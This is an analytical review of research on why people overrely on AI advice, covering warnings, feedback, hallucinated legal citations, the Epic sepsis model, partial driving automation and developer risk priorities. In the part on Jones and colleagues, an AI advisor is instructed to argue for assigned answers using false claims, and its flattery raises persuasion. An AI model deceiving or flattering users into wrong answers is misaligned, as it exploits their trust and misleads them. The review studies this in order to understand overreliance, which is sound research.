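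In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked participants to judge whether pictures of faces were real or computer-generated, with an AI's verdict above each picture. Some groups also saw a sentence giving the AI's accuracy as either 60% or 90%, which was true for half of these groups and false for the rest. Each group had about 50 people. The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI.

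| AI's actual accuracy | Told nothing | Told 60% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.8% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 62.8% | 62.4% | 65.4% |

People who read "90%" agreed with the AI three or four percentage points more often than people who read "60%", whether or not the figure was true. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people took the figure into account. They may be right, but each gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so either could easily be due to chance.

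Compared with hearing no accuracy figure, hearing the low one barely changed agreement, and hearing the high one raised it. The low figure wasn't bad news if these participants expected an accuracy of about 60%, as the game-show participants did, so this result isn't clear evidence of motivated discounting, though it resembles it.

Boyd and colleagues also think that people sense an AI's quality without being told, because agreement rose with its actual accuracy, from 48% for an AI that was right 10% of the time to 63% for one that was right 90% of the time. Much of this rise is arithmetic. If a person is right with probability h and pays no attention to an AI that is right with probability a, they will still agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

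agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

Without help, participants answered correctly about 56% of the time. By this formula, people who ignored the AI would agree with the least accurate one 45% of the time and with the most accurate one 55% of the time. So about 10 points of the 15-point difference in agreement would have appeared even if nobody had read the AI's verdicts.

The wording of an error rate might matter as well as the number. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians looking for an invented disease. The students classified tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI made a recommendation for each of the first 60 samples and was wrong on the ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Beforehand, one group read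 that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the uninformed students gave the wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read "80% correct" and 13% for those who had read "20% wrong". Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly. Only the "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the uninformed students, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. Vicente and Matute also describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after reading either version, with no difference between the two. The evidence that stating a rate can reduce overreliance somewhat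 therefore seems stronger than the evidence that one wording is better.

### A general warning

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested a similar message in two further experiments with the tissue samples, recruiting 198 and 243 people online. The message said that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, but did not say how often they are wrong. This time the AI was always wrong on samples with 60% dark cells. The second of these experiments added a group that read the warning but had no AI help.

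| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| First experiment, warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Second experiment, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Second experiment, never had an AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning reduced these errors by 12.5 percentage points in the first experiment, nearly halving them, but by only 3 points in the second while the AI was on. There is no obvious reason for the difference, because the message was identical and the task almost identical. Each estimate has a standard error of five or six points, so both could reflect the same true effect. Combining them gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 16. Even a 16-point reduction would leave the warned users in the second experiment making several times as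 many errors as people who had no AI.

The right-hand column is included because people can keep repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute think the warning protected people against this. In the second experiment, unwarned users made significantly more errors than people who had never had an AI, and warned users did not. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing warned with unwarned users, and those two groups didn't differ significantly. The first experiment supports the claim better, because the warning reduced errors across the whole task.

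A warning could also make people distrust everything, including true answers. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 questions: a true one, one with small fabrications and one with large ones. The 419 participants each saw 18 answers, six of each kind. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

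The people who saw this line rated the false answers as less accurate than the other participants did, while their ratings of the true answers didn't change significantly. They also disliked more answers, but the warning had no clear effect on how many they liked or shared. The warning seems to have made people slightly more discerning. Its effect on how differently they rated true and false answers was tiny compared with the effect of the falsehoods themselves (a partial eta squared, or share of variation explained, of 0.01 against 0.59). Nahar and colleagues asked people what they thought of the answers but didn't have them use the answers to make decisions, so the result can't show that warnings reduce reliance.

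In a 2023 study cited by Vicente and Matute, Vered and colleagues told participants about an AI's limitations and said that they could contradict its advice. The participants still followed its wrong recommendations.

### Watching the AI fail

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what people learn from using an AI several times. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The questions were hard enough that students got about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In most of the experiments the advisor was an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, using false claims if necessary.

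In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation covered a question the student had been unsure about. The AI always disagreed with the student in that conversation, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded them. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not.

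| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Adopted its answer in the fifth, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the AI's record did not affect how often people followed it. With feedback it did, but even after four errors in a row, people chose the AI's answer over their own 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimated that unsure people would change their minds by chance about 40% of the time, so the AI was still influencing their answers.

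The researchers ran the first two experiments at different times, so in a third, with 420 students, they assigned feedback at random. They also made it harder for the AI to persuade students. The fifth question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had a conversation with the AI, as before, and the rest saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

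| | AI previously always right | AI previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Everyone counted in this table gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, so the 67% is a rate of mistakes, even though the students in that group had correctly learned that the AI had been reliable. They had reason to trust an advisor with a perfect record over their own certainty, because across the studies, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The students without feedback followed the consistently wrong AI slightly more often than the consistently right one (48% against 38%), but the difference could be due to chance.

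The students without feedback could partly tell when the AI was wrong. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was arguing for a falsehood. But although they had rejected several bad arguments, they were no warier of the AI by the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. If so, a user could catch many of an AI's mistakes over months of work without ever using them to estimate how often it is wrong.

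The instructions had also given these students a general warning that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little, but it was clearly no substitute for feedback.

The percentages shouldn't be carried over to ordinary chatbots. The AI in these experiments was trying to win whether or not it was right, the students earned nothing for correct answers, and five short conversations are much less experience than a regular user has. Feedback is also rarely so clear outside the laboratory. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a job application may wait weeks for the result and still not know whether the advice was to blame.

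### Knowing the rate and following anyway

People can overrely on an AI without overestimating its accuracy. The game-show participants did overestimate it, expecting 60% accuracy from an AI that was right 20% of the time. But in Vicente and Matute's last experiment, the users who noticed errors estimated on average that about 20% of the recommendations were wrong, when the actual figure was 16.7%. Users in the experiment still gave the wrong answer on about a third of the samples where the AI did. In the first experiment, the uninformed students made the most accurate estimate of the three groups and followed the bad advice most. The students whom Jones and colleagues showed four straight errors let the AI change their minds 61% of the time in the next conversation, but afterwards rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

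These people apparently had a fair idea of the base rate and gave it too little weight when deciding about a particular case. That fits the description of base-rate neglect, and the tissue samples allow a rough estimate of how much weight the rate deserved. People without an AI got 4% of the samples with 60% dark cells wrong. Suppose a user looks at one of these samples, forms an opinion, and finds that the AI disagrees. If the user takes the AI's error rate to be 20% and its errors are independent of their own, the odds that the user is right are

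(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 6

or about 86%. A user who knew both error rates should have overruled the AI nearly every time they disagreed.

But the calculation assumes that the user forms an opinion first. In the experiment, the sample and the recommendation appeared together, so some people may have read the label and barely looked at the cells. Others may have looked but let the label influence what they saw. In either case, the problem would have arisen before they could weigh the error rate, and a better number wouldn't have helped unless it made them look at the cells.

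An overall error rate can also hide where the errors are. The AI in these experiments was never wrong on most kinds of sample and always wrong on one. A user who assumed a 20% chance of error on every sample would trust the AI too little on the easy samples, where this did no harm because the answer was obvious, and far too much on the one kind where it always failed. This is again the reference class problem, on a smaller scale, because users needed the error rate for samples in which the two colors were nearly balanced. A message telling them to check those samples themselves would probably have helped more than a percentage or a general warning, but Vicente and Matute did not test one.

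Much of the difference between the experiments may come from whether users could check the answer. Anyone who looked carefully at the tissue samples could classify nearly all of them, so a reminder to look could help. Looking harder was less helpful to students answering physics questions, because those who knew little about the subject could not tell a good argument from a bad one. They needed to be told the answers. The game-show participants were right only 35% of the time on their own, but a stated number still helped them decide how much to rely on the AI, because they could compare two success rates without knowing who was lying.

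The experiments differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a plausible explanation, including how hard the AI tried to persuade people. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversation changed 42% of minds and bare hints changed 17%, so wording alone can greatly increase reliance. The AI's record mattered in both cases, and the researchers found no clear sign that it mattered more in conversation. People may rely more on a persuasive AI to begin with, and so still rely on it more after seeing the same bad record.

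### Giving up on an AI that does better

People can also overreact to a system's errors. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in the human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

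Later work partly supports this. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, found that bad advice reduced reliance on a computer more than reliance on a person, but did not find that people generally prefer human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm, which they called "algorithm appreciation". The findings are compatible if people start out trusting computers but sharply reduce that trust after seeing them make errors.

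The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues fits this account. They paired some participants with an AI and others with another participant told to argue for an assigned answer, and gave everyone feedback. Before the advisors had a track record, the AI changed people's minds in 83% of disagreements and the human advisors in 50%. After four conversations in which the advisor had been right only twice, the AI changed people's minds in 55% of disagreements and the humans in 45%. Abandoning an AI is a mistake only if whatever replaces it is worse, and losing faith in this one was sensible because an advisor that is right half the time on two-choice questions is no better than guessing.

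Some participants in the experiments on stated accuracy clearly made that mistake. Those who knew that the game-show AI had three of the five transcripts right could have scored 60% by copying every guess, but they scored 46%. People who knew that the face-checking AI was right 90% of the time scored 65%. These users needed to rely on the AI much more than they did, and warnings would presumably have lowered their scores.

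In the game-show experiment, the reason seems to be that participants greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, but only 35% of those guesses were right. Someone who expects to be right 60% of the time would see no improvement in an AI that is 60% accurate. Users therefore need feedback on their own unaided answers as well as the AI's error rate.

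In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when only small adjustments were allowed. Participants' results also improved. They had learned nothing new about the model's error rate, which suggests that reluctance to use an algorithm is partly about control, and that people who reject one after an error may not be mistaken about how often it fails.

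### Did anyone want the AI to be right?

Wishful thinking isn't needed to explain any of these results. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose an old game show partly to keep motivated reasoning out of their experiment. Their participants had money at stake on the right answer but none on the AI, and they trusted it mistakenly because they expected too much of it. The experiment didn't include an AI that was better than people expected, so it can't show whether good news would have affected them more than bad news.

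The third experiment by Jones and colleagues allows a rough comparison of how people respond to good and bad news about an AI. Feedback showing that the AI had made no errors raised the share of students who followed it in conversation from 38% to 67%, while feedback showing four errors lowered the share from 48% to 21%. The odds of following the AI rose by a factor of about 3.3 after the good news and fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the bad. These figures are imprecise because each group had only around fifty students, but they give no sign that students were slower to accept that the AI was bad than that it was good. The students had no stake in whether the AI was reliable, and they had little reason to doubt the experimenters, who supplied the correct answers.

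Effort explains some of the overreliance better than motivated discounting does. Checking a tissue sample or working through a probability puzzle takes more effort than accepting the AI's answer. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not. Wanting to finish quickly is also a motive, but it is different from wanting the AI to be safe or accurate. It should make people skip the check whatever they have heard about the error rate, while motivated discounting should make them discount only unfavorable reports.

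Flattery is harder to classify. Jones and colleagues found that the odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high when the AI's first message flattered the participant, controlling for how the participant had opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, it probably worked through people's wish to feel clever, since they like to agree with somebody who praises them, though a human salesman could exploit that wish just as well.

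The closest evidence of motive comes from Vicente and Matute's questionnaires. In all three experiments, the people who followed the AI's bad advice most also reported the most trust in AI in healthcare. They may have excused the AI's errors because they wanted it to succeed, or they may have sincerely believed that medical AI is usually accurate. The researchers asked about trust after the task, so people might also have been justifying having just followed the AI 60 times.

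A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly giving some users a stake in the AI. For example, all participants might practice with the same AI, and then a coin toss would give half of them a share in its imaginary sales. The researcher would show both groups the same four errors, with the correct answers, and pay everyone at the same rate for accuracy on a fifth question. If the shareholders still followed the AI more than the others did, neither missing feedback nor persuasive wording could explain the difference. The experiment would also be closer to the situation of a hospital manager who has already bought the triage program and told the board that it works.

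## Organisations and professionals that keep using a system after its errors are published

Lawyers, hospitals and drivers have more at stake in an AI than the volunteers in these experiments did. They may have paid for it, planned their work around it or told other people that it works. Many have kept using systems after researchers, judges or regulators published evidence of the systems' failures. Nearly all are deployers or users, and the only developer whose response matters here is Epic, a health-software company. Nobody recorded their estimates before and after they saw a figure, so the only evidence of what they believed is what they did and how they later explained it.

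### Invented cases in court filings

When a lawyer asks a language model for legal authority, it may invent a court decision or a quotation from a real one. This became widely known in June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. According to Charlotin's public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers cited at least six nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had supplied. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

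Error rates for these tools are easy to find. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report giving about 100 drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checking more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, a higher error rate than that of the best GPT-4o model.

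A rate of 6.57% may sound tolerable, but a brief contains many citations. If a lawyer copies 20 of them from GPT-5.1 without checking, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)^20 ≈ 0.74

The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because errors tend to cluster in obscure areas of law. Newer or paid models may also do better.

### Twice the cases and twice the use

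*Commit or Abstain?* reports that Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. The database mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

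A running total can only go up, so the number of cases added per day is more informative. In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* counted 11 new cases in a week, or about 1.6 a day. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, gives 1,870 for 11 August, an increase of about 4.8 cases a day. Vaquill, which sells legal AI, reports 2,184 for 10 October, an increase of about 5.2 a day since 11 August. The daily rate had roughly tripled since that week in 2025, but it barely changed over the summer.

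Meanwhile, the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI tools at work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, according to a survey by 8am (2026), a company that sells software to law firms. The half-yearly number of US cases rose by a similar factor, about 2.2, from an average of 263 in 2025 to 574. On these figures, the number of cases per user stayed about the same.

The rate goes up with another measure of use. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that the share of law-firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47%, a factor of only 1.7. Cases per frequent user would then have risen by about a quarter. Neither survey counts briefs written with AI, and about 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, whom the surveys don't cover. Courts and opposing lawyers may also be looking harder for fakes. The count therefore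 shows a growing burden on judges, but not whether lawyers have become more or less careful.

The risk of filing a ChatGPT-drafted brief unchecked depends on how often unchecked AI citations are wrong, and the published error rates for those are high. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases then known could be called a drop in the ocean of US litigation, and Liu and colleagues report that 633,000 civil cases were pending in the federal courts in 2025. But that total includes lawsuits in which nobody used ChatGPT, so it shouldn't reassure a lawyer deciding whether to check a brief that ChatGPT drafted.

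### What the lawyers said they had believed

Many sanctioned lawyers told judges that they hadn't known AI tools could make such errors. 404 Media collected court filings in which a California lawyer said he was unaware that generative AI often fabricates sources, and a New York lawyer said he "had no idea" that such tools could invent cases. A Louisiana lawyer thought she had verified her citations in Westlaw's ordinary database but had used its AI-assisted research tool. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and also found that many of the lawyers hadn't understood that the tools make mistakes.

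These explanations are weak evidence of what the lawyers believed, because they were addressing judges who could punish them, and ignorance is a better excuse than recklessness. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a lawyer's brief. She said she had relied on public versions of cases that she believed were accurate. The court did not believe her account, concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, and fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

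That describes what lawyers ought to know, but some may still not know it. According to the D.C. Bar, 54% of firms have no structured AI training. But training doesn't always help. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a sanctioned lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

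Time pressure was another common explanation. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline, and a South Carolina lawyer blamed haste and a naive understanding of the technology. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the paper behind Liu and colleagues' article, also reports that attorneys cite lack of time. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, which would fit this explanation, since small firms have fewer people to check a brief. But most American firms are small, so we can't conclude that they make this mistake more often without knowing how many court filings come from them.

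Some lawyers probably expected to notice any errors. A Washington lawyer who had used an AI product from the legal publisher Lexis since the previous summer said he had "never had a problem" with it, but admitted that he had ignored Lexis's warning to double-check citations. Without those checks, his experience was little evidence that the product was accurate. He was in the same position as the students in the laboratory who got no feedback on the AI's answers.

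Skimming a brief for suspicious cases isn't enough to keep false citations out. If a brief has 20 citations and each has a 6.57% chance of being false, a lawyer would have to catch more than 99% of the false ones to keep the chance of filing any below 1%. Few people could do that without looking up every case. Fake cases have also become harder to recognize by instinct, because GPT-4o cited more obscure cases than GPT-3.5 did.

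Other lawyers relied on more AI to do the checking. The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, put his brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Fourteen of the 60 cases the brief cited did not exist. AI review can work well with the right tools. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web, it caught every nonexistent case in their test but only 82.6% of misquotations. Nothing suggests that the lawyer's AI reviews used such tools.

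*Flycatcher* also comes closest to showing a motive. The lawyer filed two more documents with false citations after the court had demanded an explanation for the first. The judge found that he had either known his citations were unsound or consciously avoided finding out, and entered judgment against his client. Avoiding finding out is more like leaving a report unread than discounting it, because he did not need to believe that the error rate was low. He may have sincerely trusted his AI reviews the first time, but that is hard to believe of the later filings, since the court had already told him that the reviews had failed.

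In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, another New York case, a lawyer seems to have accepted the error rate as good enough. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, he cited 23 fake cases, many of them after he had been alerted to the problem, and told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the fabrications.

A lawyer can reasonably judge that AI saves time overall, and the judges in *Fletcher* and *Flycatcher* accepted that lawyers may use it. Failing to check its citations is much harder to defend, because looking up 20 of them might take an hour or two, and a client can lose the case if one is invented. Lawyers may still benefit from skipping the check if most fakes go unnoticed. A Hawaii lawyer fined $100 over an invented case told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it's only a problem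 if they get caught.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection. It damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic's own tests gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, so random scores would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 in an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the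 patients it flagged had sepsis.

Before 2021, a hospital that had not run its own test had little evidence beyond the developer's figures. Afterwards, anyone choosing such a model could have read the study, which the press covered widely. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. But in 2022 it released a second version, which used a different kind of model and let each hospital adjust it using data from its own past patients.

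*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own AUC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
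| AUC at the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the evidence supported Epic's claim. The second version performed better than the original at every site, though most of its alerts were still false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland it had an AUC of 0.92, but only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, because fewer than 2% of the patients it scored developed the condition. The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began during that time. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% there.

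Hospitals were slower than the company to respond. All four health systems used the original version for live alerts until they installed the second. Michigan's data on the second version begin in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the poor results. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

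Ignorance of the 2021 study can't explain Michigan's delay, but other hospitals may not have known how well the model performed on their own patients, which was the figure that mattered to them. External tests of the original version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a hospital could reasonably hope for a better result than Michigan's. It could have used its patient records to check, but Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them.

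Keeping the original may also have been a sensible decision. In the 2021 study, the model flagged about 6,900 stays. In 183 of these, or about one in 38, the patient had sepsis and doctors had not given antibiotics in time. If a nurse needs five minutes to assess each flagged patient, the hospital spends about three hours of nursing time for each patient the model might have helped. That would be worthwhile if it often saved a life, but nobody showed that it did, and nurses who see dozens of false alarms may stop responding to alerts. The 2026 study did not test whether the second version saves lives either.

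The belief that staff will catch the model's errors is only partly right. A nurse who examines every flagged patient will catch the false alarms, but no alert prompts anyone to examine the patients the model misses. Doctors may recognise those cases themselves, as they did before the model existed, unless they have started to take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

Some organizations may have discounted the evidence because it was unwelcome. A hospital that has trained its staff on a model, for example, has a motive to doubt research showing that the model works badly. But no one seems to have published a study asking the more than 100 organizations why they kept the original version, and a delayed software upgrade would look the same from outside.

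Medical transcription gives users less chance to catch mistakes. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper model invented words or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. That October, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla had adapted the model to medical speech, so its error rate may have been different. Clinicians had to approve each note, but Nabla deleted the recordings, so clinicians could check the notes only against their memory of the visit.

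### Drivers who treat partial automation as self-driving

Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2022 Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users. They found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

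The risk to a driver depends on how often the system fails and the driver doesn't step in. Nobody publishes that rate, but in April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on hundreds of crashes involving Autopilot. It linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. These crashes show that drivers often fail to act when they have time, but not how well drivers usually catch errors, because the data leave out the many times a driver braked in time.

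Few drivers would have read NHTSA's report, but their cars also warn them. In an IIHS experiment published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They learned to respond quickly enough to stop the reminders from escalating, but as the weeks went by they also spent more time doing other things around the time of the reminders. Drivers can thus learn to silence such reminders without changing their view of the risk.

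Ignorance explains some of this. The differences between brands suggest that people judge what a car can do partly by its design and marketing, although different cars also attract different buyers. A driver who had read Tesla's crash comparisons, which used a poorly matched comparison group, might have believed that Autopilot was much safer than it was.

In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had told family members that the car veered toward that same barrier. He had corrected it on earlier trips, but this time he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. His experience gave him good reason to think he could catch the error as long as he was watching the road.

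Such confidence is hard to maintain safely when automation is only partial. Drivers will keep watching if they have to correct the car every few minutes, but will find it much harder to stay attentive if it goes a thousand miles without a mistake. As the system improves, the driver can therefore become less likely to catch each remaining error.

Drivers can also count on the car to catch their own errors. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot looked down for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a woman standing beside it. He testified that he had expected the system to help if he made a mistake. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him two-thirds of the blame and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

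Comfort explains these crashes better than time pressure, which has little to do with them. A driver may reasonably accept a small added risk to themselves for a less tiring journey, but the woman by the parked car had not agreed to that risk. Drivers who enjoy the comfort also have a motive to believe that the car is safe, but neither the survey nor the crash reports can show whether they believe it for that reason or are honestly overconfident.

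### Deployers that stopped

Courts publish a decision when a lawyer files a fake citation, but nobody keeps a record of lawyers who read about the risk and stopped using ChatGPT. Stopping is therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest. One lawyer in 404 Media's collection banned AI in his Texas office after a clerk's draft caused trouble, and he now requires a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. However, he was reacting to his own incident and had never used AI himself.

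The University of Michigan's hospital paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained of too many alerts as COVID patients arrived. Its researchers published their study more than a year later. The nurses' complaints apparently had a faster effect than the published AUC did, perhaps because the nurses had to deal with every false alarm.

Chicago kept using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire with microphones and software, for three years after the city's inspector general published a critical report on it. The August 2021 report found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime in only 9.1% of their responses to ShotSpotter alerts. The other alerts were not necessarily false, since a gunman may leave no trace. The city shut the system down in September 2024 under a mayor who had promised in his campaign to do so. The 9.1% figure gave opponents a strong argument, but the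 mayor's election may have mattered more to the decision.

Vanderbilt University acted much faster on a figure from the developer. In 2023 Turnitin added a detector of AI-written text to its software, which many universities use to check essays, and said the detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of human writing. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and estimated that at a rate of 1% the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The university disabled the detector in August 2023, after a few months of use, also citing Turnitin's failure to explain how it worked.

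The figure of 750 is an upper estimate, because the claimed rate was below 1% and applied only to papers that students had written themselves. But Vanderbilt, unlike many of the lawyers, had used a small error rate to work out how many errors it should expect. Its decision was also easier than a hospital's, because teachers could go on judging essays as they had before the detector, whereas a hospital that switches off its sepsis alerts has to be confident that its staff will notice the patients the model would have found.

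## How AI developers treat adverse figures about their own products

Vanderbilt could switch off a detector it didn't trust, but only Turnitin, its developer, could make it more accurate. Developers usually have the best information for checking an adverse figure about their product, and often the most to lose if the figure is correct. There is little research on how they respond, and most of it covers what developers say about their priorities or what their companies publish, which doesn't directly show what anyone believed.

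### What developers at IBM put first

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents for work such as customer support and IT maintenance. Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their own product. The researchers picked five of the risks the developer had rated as relevant at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order.

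Developers mostly ranked a risk high if it threatened the product's success. Fourteen talked about risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 about risks that would put users off, 12 about failures in live use, and 11 about fines or lawsuits. Nine considered clients' worries or current business goals. One ranked leaks of personal data high because clients were "always concerned" about them. Another set aside the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust because it would not come up until much later in the team's plans. Few developers said much about harm to third parties, such as workers who might lose their jobs.

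This order isn't necessarily callous, because a developer who cares only about the product will still fix many dangerous faults. An agent that gets credit card rules wrong, for example, hurts the bank as well as the customer. Concern for the product and concern for people diverge when the person harmed never used the product, as in most of the incidents that Li and colleagues coded.

The developers also explained why they didn't address some risks. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work involved, and 12 said that safeguards make an agent less useful, since most safeguards restrict what it can do. Ten said that other business goals came first, and nine were short of time. Fifteen said that the risk was at least partly somebody else's responsibility. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security hole, but the team that had built the tool didn't consider the hole a priority.

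A developer can give any of these reasons for not acting on a risk while fully accepting the evidence. The developer with the insecure tool, for example, clearly believed that it had a security flaw.

Fourteen developers gave a risk a lower rank because they trusted the parts of their system relevant to it. One wasn't worried that the agent would invent calls to software tools, because the team had adopted a better prompting method and its agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may have been true of this agent, but the interviews don't record what tests the team had run, or whether a bad result would have raised the risk's rank as readily as good experience had lowered it.

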